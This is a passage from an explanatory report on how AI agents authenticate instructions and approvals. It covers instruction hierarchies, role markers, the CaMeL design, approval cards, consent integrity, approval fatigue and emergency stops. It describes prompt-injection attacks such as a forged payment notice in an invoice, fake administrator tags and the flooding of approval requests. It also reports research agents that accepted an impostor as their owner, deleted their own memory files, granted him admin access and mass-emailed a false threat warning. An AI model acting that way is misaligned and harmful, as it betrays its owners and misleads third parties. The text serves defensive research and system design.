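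The developer's rule, the bookkeeper's request and the forged notice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The agent's software adds role markers to label which text came from the developer, the user, or a tool such as a search engine or file reader. The model has learned from training examples to give text more or less weight depending on its marker, but it doesn't check the markers against anything. Bank customers have similarly learned to trust text messages that appear under the bank's name.

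A labelling mistake can therefore be as useful to an attacker as a forgery. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that when software gives text a privileged label, the model lets that text influence it more because it was trained to. If the agent's software pasted the invoices in with the developer's instructions, the forged notice would gain the developer's authority, and the markers would not show the mistake.

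### Training models to rank their sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposed training models to rank instructions in a similar way. Instructions from the model's provider had the highest priority, followed by the user's, then any in a tool's output.

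OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between the provider and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule exactly. Start with B, the set of all responses the model could give, and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. At each role, let C be the set of responses that fit that role's instructions. Then

B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets share any response; otherwise B stays the same.

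The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. The building firm's developer has ruled out payments to unapproved accounts, so the model should ignore the notice.

This rule only settles conflicts. If the notice had asked the model to give the bookkeeper the number of a fraud hotline, nothing the developer or bookkeeper wrote would have ruled that out. A model that followed the formula exactly would pass the number on, as Gemini did with the false warning hidden in an email. A developer who foresees this problem can prevent it by adding a rule that text from documents never counts as an instruction.

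Guo and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini the ranking by training it on simple tasks in which a low-ranking message conflicts with a high-ranking one. For example, a high-ranking message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN. A second model, which has no safeguards, then writes messages meant to extract the PIN and revises the ones that fail. A short program checks whether the trained model followed the rule, because a language model would be easier to fool. Some tasks involve information that isn't secret, so a model that refuses whenever it sees the word "password" loses points.

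The table compares the model before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against human attackers who adapt | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Win rate in chat against the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The failure rate against human attackers fell by about two-thirds, from 36.2% to 11.8%, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 11.8% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72% of the time (1 − 0.882¹⁰), down from 99% before the training. The real figure could be higher, since people learn from each failure.

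The training barely affected scores in science and mathematics, but people liked the model's ordinary answers somewhat less. That is a minor drawback for an agent that pays bills, but perhaps not for a chatbot that only suggests recipes. When the provider's instructions conflicted with the developer's, the model followed the right ones 86% of the time both before and after the training.

Other researchers are adding more levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level version whose training accounts for how serious each violation is.

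### Markers that outside text cannot contain

A forger might type a role marker into the invoice. Providers can keep this from working by reserving special tokens for the markers. Only the provider's software can insert these tokens, and if a document contains the same characters, the software splits them into ordinary tokens.

Some models also recognise fake signs of authority typed into a message. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a researcher who sent an agent fake administrator tags and made-up commands that supposedly switched off its safety settings. The agent refused more than 14 variations and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

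A reserved marker helps only if the model relies on it, and there is good evidence that models often rely on something else. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role markers. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same in every marker, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker.

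Researchers tried the probe on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the conversation had the correct markers, 83% when it had no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's words. How the model represented the passages depended almost entirely on the way they were written.

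Documents can gain authority this way too. When Ye and colleagues marked text written in the style of a user as a tool's output, the probes gave it only a 9% to 20% probability of being a tool's output, depending on the model. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% when it measured the most. In a separate test, the researchers reworded forged passages so that they made the same argument without imitating a more trusted role, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

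Many people in the phishing experiments made much the same mistake when they judged a site by how its page looked.

Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, which would explain why human testers often beat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The results for GPT-5-Mini only partly support this. The retrained model resisted new kinds of attack, including fake messages from the provider, so it had learned more than a list of examples. But Ye and colleagues didn't test this version, and we can't tell whether it had begun to rely on the markers or had just learned a wider range of suspicious phrases.

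### Putting the limits outside the model

A more reliable approach assumes that a document will sometimes fool the model and limits what can happen next. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this by splitting the work between two models. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one model plans the task without seeing what the tools return, and the other reads the untrusted material but makes no decisions.

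At the building firm, the planner would see the bookkeeper's request but none of the invoices. It would write a short program to open each invoice, get the supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's account in the firm's records, and make the payment. The second model would read the invoices and fill in the names and amounts. It would also read the forged notice, but the program would already be written, and the second model couldn't add a step to it.

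Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as a policy layer that checks each use of a tool against the origin of the data. The firm could require that account numbers come from its own records. Even if the second model put the criminal's account number where the supplier's name should go, the software would refuse the payment. A simpler restriction, such as blocking or allowing all payments, couldn't distinguish between payments based on where the account number came from.

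CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, so a cleverly worded notice is no more likely to succeed than a clumsy one. But the second model still supplies data, which may be false. An invoice could cause it to report £9,000 instead of £900, and the firm would pay the right supplier the wrong amount. To prevent this, the firm would need another rule, such as comparing each amount with the original order. CaMeL also wouldn't stop a false warning in an email summary, because the harmful output is text for a person to read and the software has no action to block.

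The design makes the agent less flexible. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to do whatever the architect's latest email says, the planner can't write the plan without reading the email, and doing so would remove the protection. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

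### Agents that accepted the wrong owner

In the example so far, the bookkeeper is who she says she is. But agents also take instructions through email and chat, where anyone can claim to be the owner.

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed his display name to Chris, the name of an agent's owner. When he made requests in the channel he and the agent had been using, the agent detected that his account's permanent ID wasn't Chris's and refused.

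The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. The agent had no record there of its earlier suspicions, and it accepted him as Chris. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to give him administrative access. Several people had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before somebody found this gap.

Another researcher later used the same method to spread a false warning. Posing as Chris, she told the agent that a named man was threatening to hurt people and told it to alert everyone it could. The agent emailed all its contacts, and within minutes some of them were asking her about it. The recipients presumably found the warning more believable because it came from an agent they knew.

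Storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord. Shapira and colleagues note that this fix gets harder when an agent works across several services, some of which may have no dependable ID. It also relies on the model to compare the IDs every time. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an earlier system by Kodathala that gives this job to a gateway, a program on a separate computer. The gateway ties each message to an identity and checks each action against rules that the agent can't read. An agent that mistook the impostor for Chris could still ask to delete its files, but the gateway could refuse.

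Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably authenticate instructions, because the model receives both instructions and data as tokens. This seems right about the model, but a gateway can check who sent a message before it becomes tokens. The gateway wouldn't check the documents an agent reads, so it would correctly identify a bookkeeper and then let her agent read a forged invoice. A firm would need the gateway to stop impostors and something like CaMeL to protect against malicious documents.

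### Asking a stolen account whether it is stolen

A researcher emailed two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and told the agents to stop listening to the impostor.

Both agents rightly suspected a trick. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether Andy was still the one using it, and they accepted the reply of "yes" as sufficient confirmation.

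But a thief who controlled the account would also have said yes, so the agents couldn't use the answer to tell who was using the account. Similarly, a customer can't trust a caller just because a genuine code arrives, since an impostor may be able to trigger one. A customer who checks a scam text by calling the number in it makes the same mistake, because he relies on the sender to vouch for the text.

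The agents did better than that customer in one way, because they used an account they already knew instead of one the email supplied. That would have been a good way to check almost any other claim. It failed here because the email cast doubt on the account itself, and anyone who had taken it over could have answered the agents.

The agents also reassured each other on Discord, but their agreement added little evidence because both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other proof, such as a photograph, Doug refused to accept any evidence that the sender controlled. That was sensible, but it left an owner who really had lost his accounts with no way to prove who he was. Andy could have arranged a separate channel in advance, such as a colleague the agents could contact.

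### Claims to speak for Anthropic

A model's developer is an obvious target for impersonation because models give its instructions the most weight. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company.

A message's place in the conversation determines how much Claude should trust it. An Anthropic employee who writes instructions in the place reserved for developers gets a developer's level of trust. If text in a user's message claims to come from the developer or Anthropic, and nothing verifies this, Claude should generally trust it only as much as it trusts the user. Instructions in documents, emails and search results get even less trust, and Claude should treat them as information. The forged notice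 would then be a fact about the invoice that is worth mentioning to the bookkeeper. The same rule covers the hotline number that got past OpenAI's formula, if Claude recognises the text as part of a document.

Anthropic makes an exception for requests to be more careful. If the developer has allowed swearing and text in the user's message claims that the developer now forbids it, Claude can stop swearing. It would stop if the user asked, so it doesn't matter who wrote the text.

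An AI model can follow requests for more caution without checking who sent them, but this works only when extra caution is harmless. Someone who can alter a user's messages could add a plausible request for caution and make the assistant less helpful, much like the attackers who changed the template around a victim's questions.

A model that by default doubts messages claiming to come from Anthropic would also doubt a genuine one. This should rarely matter, because Anthropic says it doesn't usually interrupt conversations, but it would matter if the company ever badly needed a model to believe it.

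### A phrase reserved for the truth

Lukas Finnveden described such a situation in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025). AI companies routinely test models in made-up scenarios, and they control almost everything a model sees. If a company sincerely offers a model a reward for revealing that its goals differ from the company's, the model could reasonably suspect another test and keep quiet. The company would then lose information that might prevent a disaster.

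Finnveden proposes that the company choose an "honesty string", a particular phrase, and promise never to lie to a model when the phrase is present. The company could still invent scenarios for tests that leave the phrase out. The phrase would be public, so models could learn about it from their training data. To stop other people from using it, the company's software would remove it from everything users send. Anthropic's public test string for refusals had no such protection, so strangers could plant it in documents.

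A user could still try to convince a model that a different phrase is the real one. Finnveden suggests training models to distrust such claims. Ye and colleagues' findings give some reason to worry about this, because a message that merely sounds like a frank statement from the developer might persuade a model without any phrase.

The promise would also limit the company's testing. Before releasing a model, a company may want to see how it reacts to every kind of lie, including lies that include the phrase. A model that expects such tests has no reason to trust the phrase. Finnveden thinks a company would rarely need to both test a model fully and communicate credibly with it.

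Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) applies the idea to an imaginary company. It replaces the phrase with tags before and after the statement, so the model can tell which sentences the promise covers. Only named administrators could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review the records every quarter. The company could also give the tags a reserved token, which would be easier to filter than a phrase with many possible misspellings. Forethought calls the draft a rough research note, and like Finnveden's post, it proposes a system that has not been tested.

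Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would also help anyone who found a way around the filter.

### Secret phrases and signatures

Keeping the phrase secret doesn't solve this, because the model has to receive the phrase to recognise it. Every use therefore puts the secret into a conversation and probably into the company's records. Somebody might also persuade the model to repeat it. Anyone who sees the phrase once can add it to a false message, just as Watts could have reused the security answers he overheard from Mrs Philipp. If the model learned the phrase in training, the company can't easily change it, and copies already released may continue to accept the old one.

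Forethought considers publishing a hash of the secret phrase as a partial remedy. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the phrase but that doesn't reveal it. A model shown the phrase could, in principle, check it against the published hash, and a match would prove that the company had committed to the phrase in advance. The hash wouldn't help after a leak, because a stolen phrase would match it too.

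The private key used to make a digital signature never appears in the message. As Kodathala and colleagues explain for passkeys, someone who has seen earlier signatures still can't make a new one. But a thief could copy a whole signed message. "This conversation is not a test" may be true when it is signed and false in a later conversation where the thief pastes it. The signature should therefore also cover the time and the particular conversation, as the token on a signed phone call covers the time and both phone numbers.

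The model can't safely check the signature itself. The check involves exact arithmetic on very large numbers, where one wrong digit ruins the result, and a forger could write in the message that its signature was valid. Finnveden knew of no method that would let a model do the check within its own computation. The model could run a program to do it, but the result would come back as text, which whoever controlled the tool could fake.

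Software outside the model therefore has to verify the signature before the message reaches the model. If the signature is valid, the software puts a reserved marker around the statement, and the model relies on that marker instead of checking the signature itself.

Finnveden raises an objection to this alongside his proposal, which Redwood Research published. He argues that if a company can trust its software to check signatures, it can probably trust the same software with the simpler task of filtering out a phrase. He is probably right about a company that controls all access to its model.

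Signatures become more useful when messages pass through several companies' systems. A filter has to catch every forgery at every entry point, because a single unguarded one lets the phrase in. A signature checker only has to recognise genuine messages, so if an entry point has no checker, its messages arrive without the marker and the model treats them as ordinary text. Signatures also make misuse by staff harder, since an employee who can switch off the filter still can't sign anything without the key.

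Neither method helps if the wrong person controls the software around the model. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can insert any marker they like. The developer can too, since it owns the key, the checker and the model. Its promises may also be lies even when the signature is valid. Forethought's draft therefore relies on evidence that would be hard for the developer to fake, including quarterly public reports, protection for whistleblowers, and a commitment not to remove records of broken promises from future training data.

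## Approval prompts that show what will actually happen

Before paying an invoice, the building firm's agent can ask the bookkeeper to approve the payment. But if she sees only the agent's description of the payment, anyone who influences the agent, for example with a deceptive invoice, can also influence her decision.

Banks faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. Malicious software on a customer's computer could display one payment while sending the bank another, so the customer would approve a payment they had never seen.

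### Codes that work for only one payment

EU rules bind each approval code to a single payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid. The bank must also protect the displayed details against tampering, because a customer who sees false details could approve the wrong payment with a valid code.

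Banks don't have to ask for a code when a customer pays someone on a list the customer has already approved, or for online payments of up to €30. To stop a thief from making endless small payments, the bank must limit either their total to €100 or their number to five in a row before it asks for a code again.

A code of this kind protects customers only if they check the details that come with it. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes an experiment in which people received each code by text, along with the payment's destination account number. When half of the digits in the account number were wrong, 21% of people failed to notice. When only one digit in eight was wrong, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. International account numbers are longer, so they are even harder to compare.

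Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the phone photograph the computer screen, read the text and compare it with the bank's message. The phone read the screen correctly in 49 of 60 attempts, though today's phones would presumably do better.

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) mathematically models payments that customers confirm on a second device. Customers who compare the payment details are safe as long as an attacker controls only one of the two devices. Those who confirm without comparing are not protected if the attacker controls the device on which they started the payment.

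### What you see is what you sign

Security engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the principle that a person signing something digitally should see exactly what the signature covers. An ordinary computer can't guarantee this, because one program may display the document while another signs it, and an attacker may control either.

Hardware wallets are designed to solve this for cryptocurrency. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's private key and has its own screen. The computer prepares a transaction and sends it to the wallet, which displays the details and signs the transaction only after the owner confirms. Malicious software on the computer can't change what appears on the wallet's screen.

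In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though its staff used hardware wallets. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers had altered the software the signers used to view transactions. The software displayed a routine transfer while sending a different transaction to the wallet. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Ben Zhou, the last person to sign, admitted he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his wallet.

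Checking might not have told him much. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) explains that wallets often display data that is technically correct but reveals little about what a transaction will do, so many people approve transactions without reading it. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits recommends that signers run a checking program on a separate computer and compare the transaction hash it shows with the one on the wallet, character by character.

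The bank experiment showed that people are bad at comparing long strings. But hashes are easier to compare than account numbers, because changing any part of a transaction scrambles the whole hash. An attacker who wanted a hash that differed by only one character would have to search through an impractical number of transactions to find one.

### Four conditions for consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that write and run software. Weng calls the goal "consent integrity" and sets four conditions for it.

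Truthful rendering means trusted software outside the agent works out what to display from the action itself, whatever the agent says about it. Faithfulness means the display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether the action runs code from the internet or permanently deletes anything. The other two conditions are a trusted path, which the agent can't imitate or answer, and binding.

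Suppose an agent asks to "apply the recommended editor settings", but its command would download a program from a stranger's server and run it. Weng's prototype would name the server and warn that the command runs code from the network.

Commands are harder to describe than payments, which have an amount and a payee. A command may contain disguised text or start another program whose contents aren't visible, and no software can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee, that the software will apply the label "uninspectable" to anything it can't classify and never present it as safe.

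The prototype analyses and describes commands, and binds each approval to a single command. It doesn't include the trusted path, or the barrier needed to stop an agent from bypassing the approval software.

### One trust list, two kinds of error

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. The first contains 1,330 commands that show how to abuse ordinary tools, for example to read protected files. The prototype let 10.0% of them pass without a warning or an "uninspectable" label. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable.

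Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted tools. If a command uses a tool that isn't on the list, the prototype marks it uninspectable, even if it is harmless. It marks 83.4% of the normal examples uninspectable for this reason alone. If the tool is on the list, the command can pass without a prompt as long as the prototype finds nothing dangerous in it. Every abuse that passed without a prompt used a trusted tool.

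Adding a text editor to the list would spare programmers many prompts, but it would also let through any abuse of the editor that the prototype didn't recognise.

Better analysis can reduce the silent passes without shortening the list. Weng cut them from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the prototype to detect more kinds of file changes and more attempts to read credentials. Some of the 133 remaining passes are less alarming than they sound, since 85 only wrote to temporary folders and eight did little more than create a file or folder.

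The number of prompts is a bigger problem. The prototype would interrupt a programmer for 95.9% of the normal commands and 90.0% of the abuses, so getting a prompt would not help the programmer tell whether a command was dangerous. The comparison makes the prototype look somewhat worse than it is, because the abuses involve 478 fairly standard tools while the normal examples cover 6,503. Someone who mostly used trusted tools would see far fewer prompts.

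### An approval card outside the web page

A web page's owner chooses the label on every button, so an approval prompt that repeats the label may mislead the user. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that avoids this. When an agent is about to submit a form, the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself and displays them on a card in the browser's own frame.

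The browser also takes into account whether these details came from the user's request or the page. Just before submitting the form, it checks that the action still matches the approved card, in case the page has changed something.

Irshad and colleagues tested the browser in 24 scenarios. Without the card, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, none succeeded. The card didn't block any legitimate tasks, although the agents completed only 78% of them. A program simulated the user, so we still don't know how carefully people would read the card.

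### Following one email through Agent Step-Up

Kodathala and colleagues go further with Agent Step-Up, which moves the approval off the agent's computer. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but an attacker has made the agent blind-copy a stranger.

The agent can't send the email itself. It sends a request to a gateway on another computer, which rewrites it in a standard form called the canonical call. The gateway puts addresses and file locations into a consistent format and rejects any field the email tool doesn't recognise. It then stores the call and calculates its hash.

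If the rules require approval, the agent receives only a reference number. The user opens the gateway's page on their phone and sees a card that the gateway generated from the stored call. The title lists both recipients, with a notice below that there are two. The agent's explanation, which mentions only the boss, appears in a box marked as untrusted.

On the card, the gateway also reveals invisible characters, which could otherwise push important details off the screen. It keeps names chosen by the agent separate from the gateway's own labels, so an agent can't add an official-looking line such as "verified" to the trusted part of the card.

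To approve the email, the user unlocks a passkey on the phone. The phone signs a value that depends on the call's hash, the reference number and a random number, so the approval works only for this call. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the call it stored. If the agent then submits a version with a different recipient, the gateway rejects it.

Unlike a good hardware wallet, a passkey on a phone signs the value it receives without displaying it, so the user relies on the gateway's page to show the right card. An attacker who controlled that page could show one action and get a signature for another, but controlling only the agent would not allow this.

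Many existing tools don't even bind the agent's action to what the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks for building agents and could measure this binding in eight cases. In four of those, someone could change the agent's action after the user had approved it.

### Testing the card on programs and models

Some agents already use a language model to approve actions, so Kodathala and colleagues gave the blind-copy example to 15 models. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description but refused it when they saw the gateway's card.

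The researchers also tested 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with the agent lying about its actions. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw the card. The attacks that still succeeded involved actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as opening a web page.

The approver in this test was a program that compared every detail on the card with the user's request, which few people would do. Another program, which believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, let through 54% of attacks even with the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Until somebody tests the explanation box on people, leaving it out seems safer.

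The cards also helped on a wider set of attacks. The 15 models refused 30% of these attacks when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the cards. But with the cards they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, up from none with the descriptions.

Most of the mistaken refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholders instead of real messages in the test, and the card displayed them. The models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without these cases, the models would have refused only about 2% of the harmless requests. Real cards could still lead to mistaken refusals, because an approver who sees more details has more to object to.

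Showing fewer details can make attacks harder to catch. A simulated approver with imperfect attention let through 20% of attacks when the card showed only the payee and the amount, the two details EU rules require for payments, and 6% when it showed everything. Those two details don't suit emails, which have no amount and where the harm may lie in the text or in an extra recipient.

Showing the card on a separate phone instead of the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. The results were identical in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because the computer version had no button for approving similar actions in future. This result was almost inevitable because the experiments never let an attacker take over the computer's screen, the main threat a separate phone guards against. The phone also produces a signature that outsiders can check later. A firm that needs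 neither benefit could reasonably do without the phone.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what would happen. For example, it might name a setup script without showing what the script would do. We can't work out from incident reports how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out the times when it caused no problems.

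*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. An attacker can exploit this because a dangerous task may feel routine.

An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose by flooding the user with requests, like the repeated login prompts that wore down Uber's contractor. Agent Step-Up allows only one waiting card per session and locks out a requester after three refusals. With these limits, flooding succeeded against a simulated person 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 100% without them. An attacker could also trigger the lock to stop the agent from working, as can happen with account lockouts.

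In seven frameworks, Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding, where an agent raises many approval requests. None of the seven limited flooding within a single run, and in five the agent could raise 20 requests in one turn.

A system can try to reduce fatigue by requesting approval less often. In another simulation, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway requested approval for everything, 62% when it requested none, and 31% when it requested approval only for amounts and new payees. But most of the successful attacks in that last case used actions that no longer needed approval, and the ranking changed under different assumptions about fatigue.

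Rules that let small actions skip approval also need a cap on the total, like the one the EU applies to small payments. In the Agent Step-Up tests, an attacker could always avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones when there was no cap, but this never worked when the total was capped.

Letting users approve similar actions in advance is risky when they review requests carelessly. It cut one attack's success rate from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive simulated approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because a single mistaken approval also covered later actions.

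### Honest prompts and real people

Neither Weng nor Kodathala and colleagues tested people, but other researchers have. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described all the actions accurately.

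People who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the request. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For instance, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third let it read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later.

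The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with about 60% when people decided on every action. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. However, Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

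### When each step looks harmless

An accurate prompt can still fail to show a problem that began several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A misleading document gets the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so even an accurate prompt may give the user no reason to refuse.

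Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that traces where the file came from. It shows the user's original instruction and a single statement that the attachment contains raw invoice data and will go to the auditor. The user can check the statement by opening the records it is based on.

The researchers compared this prompt with three others. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of the four prompts.

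| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

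Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but 20 people per prompt were too few to tell. Its effect could plausibly range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people made just as many mistakes as they did with the log.

Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The tasks differed from those in the Agent Step-Up tests, but the result suggests a program that reads every detail is a poor guide to how people would behave.

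Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary work. If ten in every 1,000 requests were unsafe, then at the error rates in the table, people would approve five or six of the ten with the short description and two or three with the consequence prompt. But with the consequence prompt they would refuse about 58 more harmless requests and take nearly five hours longer. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably pay less attention, so the real benefit could be smaller.

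Some attacks never reach an approval prompt. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV biased the agent's hiring advice. An approval prompt wouldn't help here, because the agent only has to give bad advice and the person makes the hiring decision. The researchers found that a good warning should interrupt the task and be easy to check, but also that security warnings often made people trust the agent more.

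### Giving people fewer decisions

Software can stop some unsafe actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues had their tracing software block any action that broke the user's instructions or that the software couldn't assess. With one agent, this cut the share of attacks that caused an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

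These results depend on good records. When some records were missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks, because the software blocked actions it could not check. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person instead, with a note of what information is missing.

At the building firm, software could block payments to unapproved accounts and let through payments that match an existing order. The bookkeeper would then see mostly unusual cases, such as a new supplier's first invoice, and have time to ring the supplier before approving it.

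## Who may stop or restrain an AI system

Suppose the bookkeeper sees the building firm's agent paying the same invoice again and again and needs to stop it quickly. If the agent stops for anyone who emails it the word "stop", a competitor can halt the firm's payments on the day wages are due. If it stops only for someone with a passkey, and hers is on the phone she left at home, she can't stop the payments.

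An approval can usually wait for better proof, because the agent does nothing until it is approved. But if people have to prove they are authorized to stop a system, it keeps doing whatever alarmed them while they look for proof. The designer has to weigh the harm of obeying a false stop command against the harm of ignoring a real one.

### Fire alarms and emergency stops

Anyone in a building can set off the fire alarm without a password or a badge. Owners accept some false alarms, which usually send people to the car park for half an hour, because a delay in a real fire can kill people.

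Fire alarm designers try to make false alarms rare and limit the disruption they cause. Some alarm buttons sit under a plastic cover that makes a loud noise when lifted, which deters pranksters but barely delays someone who has seen a fire. In some hospitals and hotels, a single smoke detector alerts only the staff, who have a few minutes to look for a fire. A second detector, or a person pressing a button, starts the full evacuation.

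Many factory machines have a red emergency stop button that any worker can press. EU machinery law requires that the stop not create new dangers, so on a crane that holds steel with an electromagnet, it can't simply cut the magnet's power, because the steel would fall. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so a worker who is freeing a trapped hand is safe until somebody deliberately starts it.

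Emergency stop buttons need no password partly because the person pressing one has to be at the machine. Colleagues may see who pressed it, and each press stops only one machine. A stop command sent over the internet can come from another continent, and a simple program can send it to thousands of systems every minute. An AI agent that obeyed anyone's stop command would probably get far more false ones than a fire alarm does. A physical button in the office would restore some of this protection, but a bookkeeper working from home couldn't reach it.

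### Asking a model to be more careful

Someone can restrain a model without stopping it by asking it to be more cautious. Claude can follow an unverified request of this kind, such as one to stop swearing, but Anthropic tells it to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely.

The reason is that the two mistakes usually have very different costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that obeying a genuine request for caution prevents $1,000 of harm, while obeying a forged one wastes $20 of somebody's time. If p is the chance that the request is genuine, obeying is better when

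p × $1,000 > (1 − p) × $20,

which is true whenever p is above about 2%. A request to unlock something may have the costs the other way round. If a genuine one is worth $20 and a forged one does $1,000 of harm, the model should obey only if p is above about 98%.

The argument fails when other people depend on what the model does. A pharmacy, for example, might use a model to warn patients about dangerous combinations of medicines. Someone could forge a responsible-sounding message telling the model to be careful and leave all medical advice to doctors. If the model obeyed, patients would no longer get those warnings. If obeying the forgery does $5,000 of harm instead of $20, the model should obey only if the message is more than 83% likely to be genuine.

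The pharmacy case also shows that whether a change seems "more careful" can depend on how it is worded, since the forged message both restricts what the model says and removes a protection. Anthropic's guidance covers part of this problem. When a life is at risk, Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the developer has restricted it to other subjects. But most harm from missing help is not life-threatening. The pharmacy could protect its warnings by listing them as a function that only a verified administrator can turn off, whatever reason the request gives.

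### Accepting shutdown without obeying every message

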